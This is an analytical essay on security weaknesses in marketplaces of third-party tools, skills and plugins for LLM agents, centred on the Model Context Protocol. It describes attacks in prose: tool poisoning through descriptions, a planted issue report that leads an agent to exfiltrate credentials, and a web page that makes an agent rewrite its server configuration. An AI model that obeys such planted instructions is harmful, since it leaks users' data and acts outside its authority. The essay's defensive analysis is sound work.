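# Why Marketplaces of Third-Party Tools for LLM Agents Are Hard to Secure

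## How agents get tools from strangers

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files or sending email. A language model by itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model calls them. Some tools come with the agent. Many more are written by strangers who post them online for anyone to install, much like phone apps or browser extensions. Services called registries, or marketplaces, list these tools, and by mid-2026 one of them listed more than a million items.

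Third-party tools are useful because no single company could write a connector for every accounting package and calendar. But they also put a stranger's code and text inside a program that may hold the user's passwords and read the user's mail. Computer scientists worked out half a century ago which protections such a program should have, yet tool marketplaces often lack them. Research on why is recent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers relevant to agent security, and 45 of them date from 2024 or later.

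### One tool, from the editor to the call

Suppose a programmer uses a popular accounting package and dislikes searching it by hand. She writes a short function that takes an invoice number and returns the customer, the amount and the due date. So far this is ordinary code, and no language model knows it exists. To make it a tool she adds a definition:

```json
{
  "name": "find_invoice",
  "description": "Look up one invoice by its number. Returns customer, amount and due date.",
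  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "invoice_number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["invoice_number"]
  }
}
```

The definition has a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters, here just one. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in published tools, calls the function behind the definition the handler.

Next she needs a way for other people's agents to reach the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets agents discover and call tools that separate programs offer. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and it can run on the user's own machine or on a remote one. She wraps her function in an MCP server, posts the code and lists the server in a registry. The registry may hold only the listing, with the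 code stored somewhere else.

A bookkeeper at another firm finds the listing and adds the server to his host, the application that runs his agent, connects the agent to tools and enforces any permissions that exist. He also gives the server his login for the accounting package. The host requests the server's list of tools, receives the lines above and places them in the model's context, the text the model works from. When the bookkeeper asks whether invoice 2026-0417 is overdue, the model matches the question to the description and outputs a tool name and an argument. The host passes these to the server, where the handler looks up the invoice. The host then adds the result to the context, and the model uses it to answer.

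The bookkeeper may never have seen the definition, and the model never saw the code. The table shows who controls each part.

| Part | Who controls it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in the registry | The author, within the registry's rules | The user's decision to install |
| Name, description, parameters | The author | The model's choice of tool and how to call it |
| Handler | The author | What actually happens |
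| Argument in a given call | The model | Which invoice the handler looks up |
| Result | The author's handler and the data it reads | The model's next step |
| Permissions | The host's maker and the user | How much damage a bad tool can do |

Most of the rows belong to the author. The description is unusual because it serves as documentation and also enters the model's context, where a model may treat it as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding orders in descriptions, a technique known as tool poisoning. An earlier design, shown in the sample plugin file in OpenAI's 2023 announcement *ChatGPT plugins*, has separate descriptions for the human and the model. The Model Context Protocol documentation has a single description field, labelled "human-readable", although the text usually affects a model's behaviour rather than a person's.

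The programmer could also have published a skill instead of the function. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An invoice skill might be half a page on where the accounting package keeps its invoices and what to do when a due date is missing. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how loading works. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation. If a request seems to match a skill, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens other files in the folder only when it needs them. An agent can also run a script without the model reading it, as in Anthropic's example, where Claude runs a bundled Python script on a PDF without loading either file into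 its context.

She can ship the server and the half page together as a plugin, an installable package that can bundle skills, MCP server settings and other extensions for an agent.

### Why tools are cheap to make

The invoice tool took no special expertise to write. Its handler is an ordinary function, and its description is two sentences long. An author who already runs a web service can write even less, because the tool can be a thin wrapper around that service.

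Skills are even easier to write, since a skill need not contain any code. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the format's specification "deliciously tiny" and thought anyone could read it in a few minutes, though he also thought it left a good deal undefined. Product managers and analysts already write skills for their own work, according to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*. Packaging adds little effort, since the Agent Plugins specification, a common format for plugins, requires only two fields in the description file, the specification's version and a name.

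A tool's author may also have a model write it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* advertised that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's model at the time, was "adept at quickly building MCP server implementations". That was two years ago, and current models are much better at programming. For skills, Anthropic suggests finishing a task with Claude and then asking Claude to record what worked as a new skill. Its engineers hope that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

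Publishing can be nearly as easy. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the registry is open by default, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old can upload a skill. The age requirement slows down someone who needs many new accounts immediately, but it does little against someone who can plan ahead.

### From invited partners to open marketplaces

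OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, and Willison (2023) guessed in *ChatGPT plugins* that the feature could launch or kill a thousand startups. Twelve companies, including Expedia and Slack, built the first plugins, and OpenAI invited more developers from a waitlist. The plugins called their developers' services, so installing one did not put a stranger's program on the user's computer. Even so, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email, misuse the information that users sent them and perform prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. OpenAI has since retired that plugin system.

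MCP followed on 25 November 2024. Anthropic said that until then, every new data source had needed its own custom connection. With a shared protocol, an author could write a server once and reach any compatible agent, without waiting for an invitation. At launch, Anthropic also added support for local servers to its desktop application. Local servers are programs that run on the user's own machine, so users had to trust them more than they had trusted the 2023 plugins.

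Anthropic introduced agent skills on 16 October 2025 and made the format an open standard on 18 December. OpenClaw appeared in the same months and got its current name at the end of January 2026. People run it on their own computers and talk to it through chat applications, often after giving it access to their email and calendars. Its registry, ClawHub, grew fast and soon attracted attackers.

On 6 August 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package format for skills and MCP servers. An author can now build a plugin once, harmful or not, and ship it to several agents. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) list what the format omits, including a permission model, sandboxing (running a program in an enclosure that limits what it can touch) and any check of trust or provenance.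 They argue that a code editor and a managed company platform owe their users different things, so each should set its own rules. This is a reasonable way to design a file format, but it leaves a plugin's safety to whichever agent loads it.

Marketplaces have grown as they have become more open. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports figures, collected from other sources in June 2026, of over 1.6 million skills on the SkillsMP marketplace and over 64,000 on ClawHub. Daily submissions on the major platforms had at one point risen from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. For MCP, Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers from public registries and GitHub and found 90,200 tools in them, about nine per server. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building servers and clients.

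None of these numbers measures how many tools are in use. A listing can be a duplicate, an abandoned experiment or a tool that only its author ever ran, and automated systems repeatedly download the same software kit. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* mentions that each listing has its own download and install signals, which are closer to a measure of use, but a total of listings leaves them out. Exposure depends on installs, because a malicious skill that nobody installs harms nobody, but reviewers would have to check every listing. At ten minutes each, which is fast for a folder that may contain scripts, one full-time reviewer would need more than five years to check ClawHub's 64,000 skills once, and 500 new skills a day would occupy ten more reviewers.

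### What security by design asks for

Security by design means building protections into a product and its defaults from the start, instead of leaving them to its users. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, is the classic statement of what those protections should look like. It sets out eight design principles, five of which apply directly to tools for agents.

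Least privilege, the best-known principle, means that a program should have only the access its job requires. The invoice tool should be able to read invoices, but not the payroll or the rest of the bookkeeper's disk. Fail-safe defaults means that a tool has no access until someone grants it, so a forgotten setting denies access. Complete mediation means checking every access. For an agent, this implies checking each tool call, because approval at installation reflects only what the user knew then.

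Separation of privilege means requiring two approvals for an action when relying on one would be dangerous. If the tool could also pay invoices, a payment might need both the agent's request and a person's approval. Finally, psychological acceptability means making the protection easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit. This limits how strictly a designer can apply the other principles. If a host checks every action by showing the bookkeeper forty confirmation boxes a day, he will be clicking yes without reading them by the second week.

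Chen and colleagues give an example of what happens without these protections. A developer asks an agent to summarize the recent problem reports on a project. One report contains hidden instructions to copy the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has all the developer's access, so each step runs as a normal local action, and nothing in the logs looks like a break-in.

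The principles from 1975 are easier to apply to an individual tool than to an agent, because they suit programs whose job can be stated in advance. Chen and colleagues raise this problem themselves. An agent's behaviour takes shape at run time, out of the model's output, retrieved text, tool results and often vague requests, and they argue that no amount of testing before release can rule out unsafe behaviour. They propose treating the agent like a human delegate whom one only partly trusts, by limiting its authority and preparing to recover when it goes wrong. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant, since nobody can list in advance everything it will need to do. But anybody can list what `find_invoice` needs to do, and a host could hold the tool to that list.

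In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. They called on software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and argued that customers should not bear the burden alone.

In a tool marketplace, it is hard to say who the maker is. The bookkeeper's setup involves the tool's author, the registry, the host's maker and the groups that write the standards. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, divides the duties among them and observes that no single organization owns the whole stack. Trust and execution are left to publishers, provenance systems and each client's policy. Security advice is likewise split between plugin authors and users. In its *Security & Privacy* guidance, OpenAI asks plugin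 authors to request only the access they need and to get the user's explicit consent. Anthropic recommends that users install skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly audit anything less trusted, starting with the files. Red Hat (2026) warns that users of plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depend entirely on the maintainer's personal discipline, because installing a plugin gives its developer the same access that the user has. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the checking to the bookkeeper, who cannot read Python.

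### Vetting, provenance and the author's intent

Someone else could do part of that job for him. Vetting is the checking of a tool, by people, scanners or both, before a registry lists it or a user installs it. OpenClaw says ClawHub combines gates at upload, automated checks, user reports and action by moderators. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who published a tool and exactly which code or text they published.

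A tool's provenance is easy to confuse with its safety. A reviewer might read an anonymous skill line by line and find nothing wrong with it, while a tool with perfect provenance can do something terrible. In *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, Kanellopoulos proposes a scheme for signing tool definitions but acknowledges that the signature remains valid even if a tool described as reading a file actually deletes it. Provenance still identifies someone to hold responsible and makes it possible to detect changes to the text.

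Vetting also has to catch both malicious and vulnerable tools. A malicious tool does harm because its author wants it to, while a vulnerable one comes from an honest author who left a flaw that somebody else can exploit. For example, if the programmer's handler pastes the invoice number straight into a database query, an attacker could enter a "number" written to retrieve every invoice in the system. A malicious author would have the handler send each invoice to his own server. Both tools would have the same definition as a safe one, so neither the model nor the bookkeeper could tell the three apart by reading it.

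A careless author can also make a server vulnerable by combining tools that look safe separately. Zha and colleagues, who assume that the server's author is honest, describe a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first refuses dangerous commands but checks only the command's text, so an attacker can use the second to write a forbidden operation into a file and then use the first to run that file. Neither tool calls the other in the code, so a reviewer tracing the calls would find no link between them. The model or the user creates the link at run time by using one tool after the other.

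Newer versions of MCP give honest tool authors more chances to make mistakes. Since July 2026 the protocol no longer keeps track of a session between calls, so a tool that has to store information between calls gives the model a label to pass back later. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, likes the change but cautions that it makes tool authors responsible for ensuring that a label works only for its intended purpose and eventually expires.

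Confusing carelessly written tools with malicious ones badly distorts any estimate of how dangerous a marketplace is. Guo and colleagues cite one study in which over 26% of skills in major marketplaces had at least one security-relevant defect, and another, by the security company Snyk, that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or roughly 2%. The samples differ, so the comparison is inexact, but treating the first figure as the share of malicious skills would overstate that share by a factor of ten or more. The remedies also differ. A careless author will usually welcome a bug report and publish a fix, whereas the registry has to remove a malicious author's tool, warn the people who installed it and expect the same person to return under another name.

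## What the protocols and registries guarantee

A malicious tool can do only as much harm as the system around it allows. If the bookkeeper's host let the invoice tool reach only the accounting service, he would have much less reason to worry about who wrote it. Such limits could come from the protocol that connects the tool, the format that packages it or the registry that lists it.

The MCP specification is the most detailed of these documents. It follows the convention of using MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations, which a programmer may set aside for a good reason. Anyone can still run software that violates either.

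### How a stranger's text reaches the model

The programmer's description of the invoice tool enters the model's context alongside the host's instructions and the bookkeeper's question. No one is ever required to compare the description with the handler.

The model receives all of this as text. A host can label the description as third-party documentation, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others. This helps, but a trained tendency is weaker than a rule that a program enforces. The Model Context Protocol maintainers concede in a March 2026 post that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They were discussing web pages, emails and calendar events, but a tool description enters the same context.

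Schneider considers a misleading tool description worse than misleading documentation for ordinary software in *Why MCP security is different*. A programmer consults documentation while writing code, which then stays as it is, whereas an agent's model works from the description every time it uses the tool.

The model has to act on a tool's description, because the description is its basis for choosing the tool. Honest descriptions often need to affect more than when the model calls that tool and with what argument, so a host that limited them to this would block some useful instructions. For example, "Look up the customer's number first" is good advice for a tool that takes a customer number, and it makes the model call a different tool. A poisoned description can have the same form, with a private file in place of the customer number.

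MCP's maintainers themselves rely on tool descriptions to influence the model. For a server that keeps shopping baskets, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends stating in the description when a basket expires, so that the model has this information before it creates one.

A host's maker could also replace the author's description of each tool with its own. That seems feasible for a few dozen popular tools, but hopeless for the 90,200 that Zha and colleagues found. Even this limited fix wouldn't work for skills. An agent loads the half page on invoices in order to follow it, so a skill without instructions would have no purpose.

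The protocol keeps servers separate. One of the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the history and passes each server only what it needs, so a weather server cannot directly request invoices from a bookkeeping server. But the descriptions from every server end up in the same context. A weather server's description can therefore mention the invoice tool, and the model may then pass data between the two servers, which neither could do directly.

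### What the specification requires

In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, the clearest warning about untrusted text concerns annotations, optional labels that an author attaches to a tool. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Clients, the parts of a host that communicate with servers, MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The June 2025 version had the same warning (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

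The warning does not mention the description, which is a separate field. The overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), is broader and covers "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", which could be read as including the description field. Even so, it is unclear what a client should do with an untrusted description, because hiding it from the model would disable the tool.

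The table shows how the main security rules on the July 2026 page about tools divide between clients and servers.

| Matter | Who has the duty | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted | Client | MUST |
| Give a human the ability to refuse a call | Application | SHOULD |
| Ask before sensitive operations and show the user the inputs | Client | SHOULD |
| Validate results before the model sees them | Client | SHOULD |
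| Keep a log of tool use | Client | SHOULD |
| Validate inputs, control access, limit call rates, sanitize outputs | Server | MUST |
| Screen the text of the description | Nobody | No rule |

Most of the binding requirements fall on servers, and they are useful when the server's author is honest. A programmer who pastes an invoice number straight into a database query has broken the rule about validating inputs, and a reviewer can point to that rule. A malicious author will ignore it, and the measures that would protect the bookkeeper from that author are mostly recommendations to the host's maker. The binding requirements therefore do little against a hostile server, but they do exist, as the table shows. Mohiuddin overstates the problem in a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, which claims that the specification has no binding security requirements.

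The rules are much stricter where a program can check compliance. For example, tool authors can mark a parameter to be copied into a web request's header. If the header's name contains a line break, a client using the web transport MUST drop the whole tool. A few lines of code can find a line break, but nobody has a comparably simple test for whether a sentence will mislead a model.

The November 2025 overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This sounds stronger than the current page, but the "must" is in lower case, and in that document the word has formal force only in capitals. The maintainers also admit there that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and they ask implementers to build consent screens and access controls instead.

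### What changed in July 2026

The July revision improved security considerably, but mostly in how clients and servers identify themselves and handle logins. Suppose the bookkeeper signs in to his accounting service through the host. If the reply names the login service that issued it, the client must now check that name against the service it contacted. It must also keep the resulting credentials tied to that service. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), a client may no longer reuse its own credentials with a different login service. The Agentic AI Foundation says these measures make a credential from one setting less likely to work in another.

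Akamai, an internet security company, says the revision ends several older risks, including the hijacking of protocol sessions and unsolicited prompts from servers. It also warns of new risks, such as the abuse of long-running background tasks.

Two of the smaller changes affect the list of tools. A server must now attach a hint about how long a client may keep the list before requesting it again, and it must not vary the list from one connection to the next. The second rule does not prevent a server from showing reviewers a clean list and everyone else a different one. A malicious server can break the rule, and even a compliant one may vary the list with the caller's authorization or change it over time.

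The maintainers also began retiring Roots, a feature that let servers request a list of the folders they should work in. Retiring it removes little protection, because a server could still open other folders if the operating system allowed it.

The listed changes don't alter how a host should treat a description. The bookkeeper's password is now less likely to reach the wrong server, but the server he chose can still misuse it. The agenda of the Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group still includes checking whether a server is what it is advertised to be before a client uses it.

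### What a registry listing proves

The official MCP Registry makes a narrower check, on whether a publisher controls the name on a listing. Publishers can prove this through a GitHub account, a record in the domain name system (DNS) or a file served over HTTP from the domain. A stranger therefore cannot publish a server under a domain name that the accounting company owns, which prevents the most direct kind of impersonation.

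Somebody can still register a similar domain and pass the same check. The check is also less informative when the publisher is an individual. The bookkeeper learns that the invoice server belongs to a particular GitHub account, but he has never heard of its owner. A server also gives its own name when it connects to a host, but two servers may use the same name, so Model Context Protocol warns clients not to rely on it to tell servers apart.

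The Registry stores only listings. Package registries store the code and may scan it, and marketplaces that reuse the listings can add their own checks. The Registry's maintainers tell users to assume minimal moderation. Minimal moderation is a reasonable policy for a shared catalogue, provided that someone downstream does the checking.

MCP registries cannot be assumed to keep out malicious entries. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company's researchers got a malicious test entry into nine of the eleven registries they tried.

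### The five principles, applied to the defaults

The next table applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to each format before a particular host adds protections of its own.

| Principle | MCP | Skills | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | No for local servers, partly for remote ones | No | No |
| Fail-safe defaults | For annotations only | No | No |
| Complete mediation | For tool calls, but not for what the handler then does | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
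| Separation of privilege | Recommended | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
| Psychological acceptability | Left to the host | Left to the host | Left to the host |

A local MCP server normally violates **least privilege** because it runs with the permissions of the user who started the host. The invoice server only needs to contact one web address, but it can also open the payroll, the bookkeeper's saved passwords and any other file he can open. A skill's script has whatever access the agent has when it runs the script, and a plugin gives the same access to everything it contains.

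Remote servers do better, since the invoice server could run on the programmer's machine and have no access to the bookkeeper's disk. If the accounting service offers a login that permits only reading invoices, he can give the server that login and come close to what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted. But the accounting service would be enforcing the limit, and it can do so only for its own data.

MCP does better on **fail-safe defaults**, at least in principle. According to the maintainers' March post, a client should assume that a tool with no annotations changes things, perhaps destructively, and deals with the outside world. But many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these assumptions. An author can also label a destructive tool as read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing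 that it's not trustable". The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers say that most clients in practice treat installation itself as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions.

MCP's architecture helps with **complete mediation** because each call passes through the host, which can inspect it, show it to the user or refuse it. But the host mediates only the request, not what the tool's handler does in response. Suppose the agent requests invoice 2026-0417 and the handler then copies the whole customer list to another machine. That copying never passes through the host, and the result returned to the host can look normal.

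Consent has the same gap, because the bookkeeper approves one server by name but in effect agrees to everything it relies on. The server's start command may download a package that depends on other packages by other authors, and on a local machine all of that code runs with his permissions. The handler may also call a web service run by someone else. A plugin widens the gap by bundling several servers and skills in one installation. A skill can widen it later if its instructions direct the agent to download a program that was never in the skill's folder.

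Approval at installation also reveals little about the risks of combining tools. The maintainers' post discusses Willison's "lethal trifecta", an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Each of these may be harmless alone, but together they let an attacker plant an instruction in an email or web page that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out. The bookkeeper could create this combination by adding a harmless messaging tool to two harmless tools he approved last month. The maintainers conclude that the risk depends on the session as a whole, so a label on a single tool cannot describe it.

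MCP comes closest to **separation of privilege** by recommending that a human be able to refuse tool calls, and a host can enforce this. But a malicious handler on the user's machine can act without making another tool call, which gives no one a chance to refuse.

**Psychological acceptability** may be the hardest principle to satisfy through a standard. According to the same post, people who build autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so users had to decide without seeing even the author's own claims about the tool. MCP's official advice for local servers, as summarized by the security company Penligent, is to show the exact command, explain that it will run code on the machine and ask for explicit approval. A programmer could use that information, but the bookkeeper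 would be approving a command he can't interpret.

### The dispute over local commands

In 2026 these defaults led to a public dispute between OX Security and MCP's maintainers over stdio, the transport for local servers. With stdio, the host starts a server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the process's standard input and output. The host needs a command to start the server, typically from a configuration file, and MCP's official software kits run the command they receive.

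OX regards this as a critical flaw in the architecture. Its main concern is products that let an outsider influence the command. For example, if a website for building agents lets visitors add a server through a form and passes the form's contents to the kit, a visitor can run almost any command on the site's machine. OX reports that its researchers executed commands on six live platforms, and it lists ten affected products, three of which had patches when it published.

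*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes an attack that needed no form. The target was Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. A web page could contain hidden instructions that led the model to edit the file listing Windsurf's MCP servers. Windsurf then ran the new command without user approval.

OX places the responsibility on the kits because every developer who builds on them inherits this behaviour. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary that sides with OX, lists the company's four proposed remedies:

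- The kits would start servers only from a declared manifest, instead of from an arbitrary command.
- They would block high-risk programs by default, using an allowlist.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode before using commands with changing arguments.
- Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities.

OX argues that changing the kits would protect every downstream product at once. It adds that leaving protection to each product has already failed in some cases, such as Flowise, an agent-building tool whose filters OX's researchers bypassed.

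Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, the company said that the behaviour was expected, that the execution model was a secure default and that developers were responsible for cleaning their inputs. bdtechtalks reports that Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, also told OX that the behaviour was by design. The companies argue that a universal standard should not restrict which programs developers can start.

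According to the security policy of the Model Context Protocol project, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the project's software development kit cannot defend the host against it. Because the transport "is not a sandbox", anyone who wants a local server to have fewer privileges has to enforce that separately. Anthropic argued, according to ai-blogpost, that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the vulnerability to a lower layer.

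OX's own finding about Upsonic, another agent framework, supports that last argument. Upsonic already had an allowlist, but OX bypassed it through the arguments to `npm` and `npx`, standard commands that can download and run packages. Many local servers are started with these commands, so blocking them would block ordinary tools, but allowing them could admit a package from anyone.

OX's largest numbers also need careful reading, because the 150 million figure is a count of downloads and the 200,000 vulnerable instances are an upper estimate. The six platforms and ten products are better evidence because they involve specific ways for an attacker to reach the command.

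For marketplace tools, the maintainers seem right that cleaning the command would achieve little, because a person who installs a malicious server has chosen to run it, however innocent the command looks. But OX has the stronger argument about the dangerous-mode switch. The transport would still work for anyone who turned the switch on, and developers would have to notice the risk before passing a visitor's text to the operating system. This is the purpose of a fail-safe default, and it is a weak objection that careful developers can manage without one.

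### The case for a thin protocol

The maintainers argue more broadly that MCP should do few things, and there is a good argument for this. A protocol is an agreement about messages, so it cannot stop a process from opening a file. An operating system can do that, as can a host that runs the process in a sandbox, and a login service can refuse a request for payroll data. Rules should be enforced by the system that controls access, because a rule written anywhere else works only if the software it is meant to restrain follows it.

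Hosts differ too much for one rule to suit them all, a point Hou, Wang and Blount also made about plugins. A confirmation before every call might be right for an assistant that pays bills but impractical for an agent that runs ten thousand tests overnight in a disposable machine. If the specification required confirmation, makers of hosts for such testing agents would ignore the requirement, and users of the bill-paying assistant would learn to approve calls without reading them. Jones likewise defends a protocol that defines the contract between client and server and leaves the surrounding concerns to other systems. The web developed in much the same way. HTTP does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy, and browsers separately confine its code.

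In their March post, the maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint can inform a host's decision even if some authors get it wrong. Anything that is useful only if it is true is a contract, and they would put it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

This explains why MCP cannot promise that `find_invoice` only finds invoices, but not why the tool's definition has no field for listing the files and web addresses that the handler needs. A malicious author can gain from a false "read-only" annotation, because a host that believes it may skip a confirmation. He would not gain by leaving something out of a permissions list that the host enforces, because his tool would then be unable to use it. To read the payroll, he would have to list it, and that would look strange on a tool for finding invoices.

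Such a list would still need hosts willing to enforce it, and some tool authors would request every permission. But it is compatible with a thin protocol, because the protocol would only carry the request and the host would decide what to grant.

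## What economics and earlier marketplaces predict

A permissions list for tools would not be new, since Chrome extension developers already have to declare in a manifest file which restricted browser functions they want to use. If tool marketplaces lack a protection that browser makers built years ago, the reason may be more economic than technical. Economists have analysed markets with a similar problem since 1970, and security researchers have measured outcomes in several earlier software marketplaces.

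### Why careful authors go unrewarded

Someone selling a used car usually knows whether it is any good, but the buyer doesn't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can drive good cars off the market. Because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones (the "lemons"), both sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars stop selling too.

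In Akerlof's numerical version, quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every owner ought to sell. But at a price *p* within that range, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, which makes the average quality on offer *p*/2. A buyer values such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Raising the price above 2 doesn't help, so nobody sells a car.

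The bookkeeper choosing an invoice tool, like the car buyer, may be unable to tell a good product from a bad one. A tool whose handler checks its inputs can have the same listing as one whose handler doesn't, so a programmer who spends a week making her tool safe may get no more installs than a rival who spends an afternoon.

Unlike used cars, many tools are free, so there is no price to fall, and a careful author has no particular reason to withdraw. Akerlof's more general observation fits better. When buyers judge by the average, the benefits of good quality go mostly to sellers as a group. The careful programmer slightly improves the marketplace's reputation but does all the extra work herself. Faults can also be harder to detect in tools than in cars. A car's owner learns its faults by driving it, but the bookkeeper may never find out that a tool copied his invoices, in which case he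 can't warn anybody else.

Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but the usual open-source licences disclaim any warranty. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere. The threat of losing customers might discipline an accounting company that publishes its own server, but an unknown author can return under a new name. Even a famous name is useful only if the marketplace checks who is using it.

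### A security review that doesn't pay

The table gives a small example of how an honest author can decide against a review that would be well worth its cost. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the reasoning rather than to estimate real costs.

| Quantity | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of a security review to the author | $600 |
| Number of users | 200 |
| Chance of a serious attack without the review | 5% |
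| Chance of a serious attack with the review | 1% |
| Loss to each user if an attack happens | $500 |
| Loss to the author if an attack happens | $2,000 |

The review lowers the chance of an attack by four percentage points. This reduces the author's expected loss by $80 (4% of $2,000) and the users' combined expected loss by $4,000 (4% of $100,000). The review would cost the author $600, leaving her $520 poorer, so she skips it even though it would prevent $4,080 in expected losses.

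Her users could easily cover the cost of the review by paying $3 each, and each would gain $20 in expected safety. But as in Akerlof's market, buyers cannot see what they are getting. They cannot tell whether she did the review, so a less honest author could take the $3 and do nothing.

Her decision would reverse if she had to bear $15,000 of the loss, about 15% of the total, or if the review cost less than $80, because the review would then pay for itself. Reviews may already be getting that cheap, since AI models can review a short handler for very little money. Cheap reviews would help careless authors much more than they would restrain malicious ones, who don't want to find the flaw.

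### Those who could prevent the harm

The tool's author could protect the bookkeeper, but so could the registry, by rejecting the tool, and the host's maker, by confining it. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that security tends to fail when the people able to protect a system are not the ones who suffer if it breaks.

His best example concerns cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

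Anderson's account of software platforms applies even more closely to tool marketplaces. A platform becomes more valuable to users as more developers write for it, and more users attract more developers, so an early lead can decide the whole market. The owner therefore needs to win developers over, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson considered it rational, under these conditions, to ship early, fix problems later and leave much of the security burden to users. Anthropic's advice that users audit the files of less trusted skills also puts this burden on users, whatever the company's motive.

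A marketplace has a similar reason to accept listings freely, since each new tool may attract a user and each rejection annoys an author. But a marketplace full of malware eventually loses users, and a company that sells a host to other businesses has a reputation to protect. Owners do sometimes remove listings. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) found that 52% of the Chrome extensions in a four-year collection had left the store by the end, and that Google had taken down 79% of those for breaking its rules. Anderson's reasoning predicts too little security, or security that comes late, rather than no security at all.

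Independent evaluation can go wrong for the same reason. Anderson describes a European scheme in which the vendor paid for the evaluation of a security product, rather than the government that relied on the result. This gave vendors a motive to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. A "reviewed" badge on a tool would have the same weakness if the tool's author chose and paid the reviewer.

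### What authors and users do in practice

If nobody rewards developers for security, they are likely to neglect maintenance in particular, because it brings in few new users. Browser extensions fit this prediction. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that developers had never updated 60% of the extensions in the store, and that a third of extensions used library versions with known vulnerabilities. It also found that half of the 184 extensions that earlier work had found vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later.

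The first of these figures is weak evidence of neglect, because an extension that has never changed may simply work. The last is much stronger evidence, because the flaws were known. About 64% of extensions had fewer than 100 users, and an author with 80 users and no income from them has little reason to spend a weekend fixing a flaw. Many agent tools probably have authors in the same situation.

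Users don't make up the difference by checking carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of consent prompts for MCP tools, only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Sixteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but a larger set of complaints shows the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision, with some cases in both groups. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

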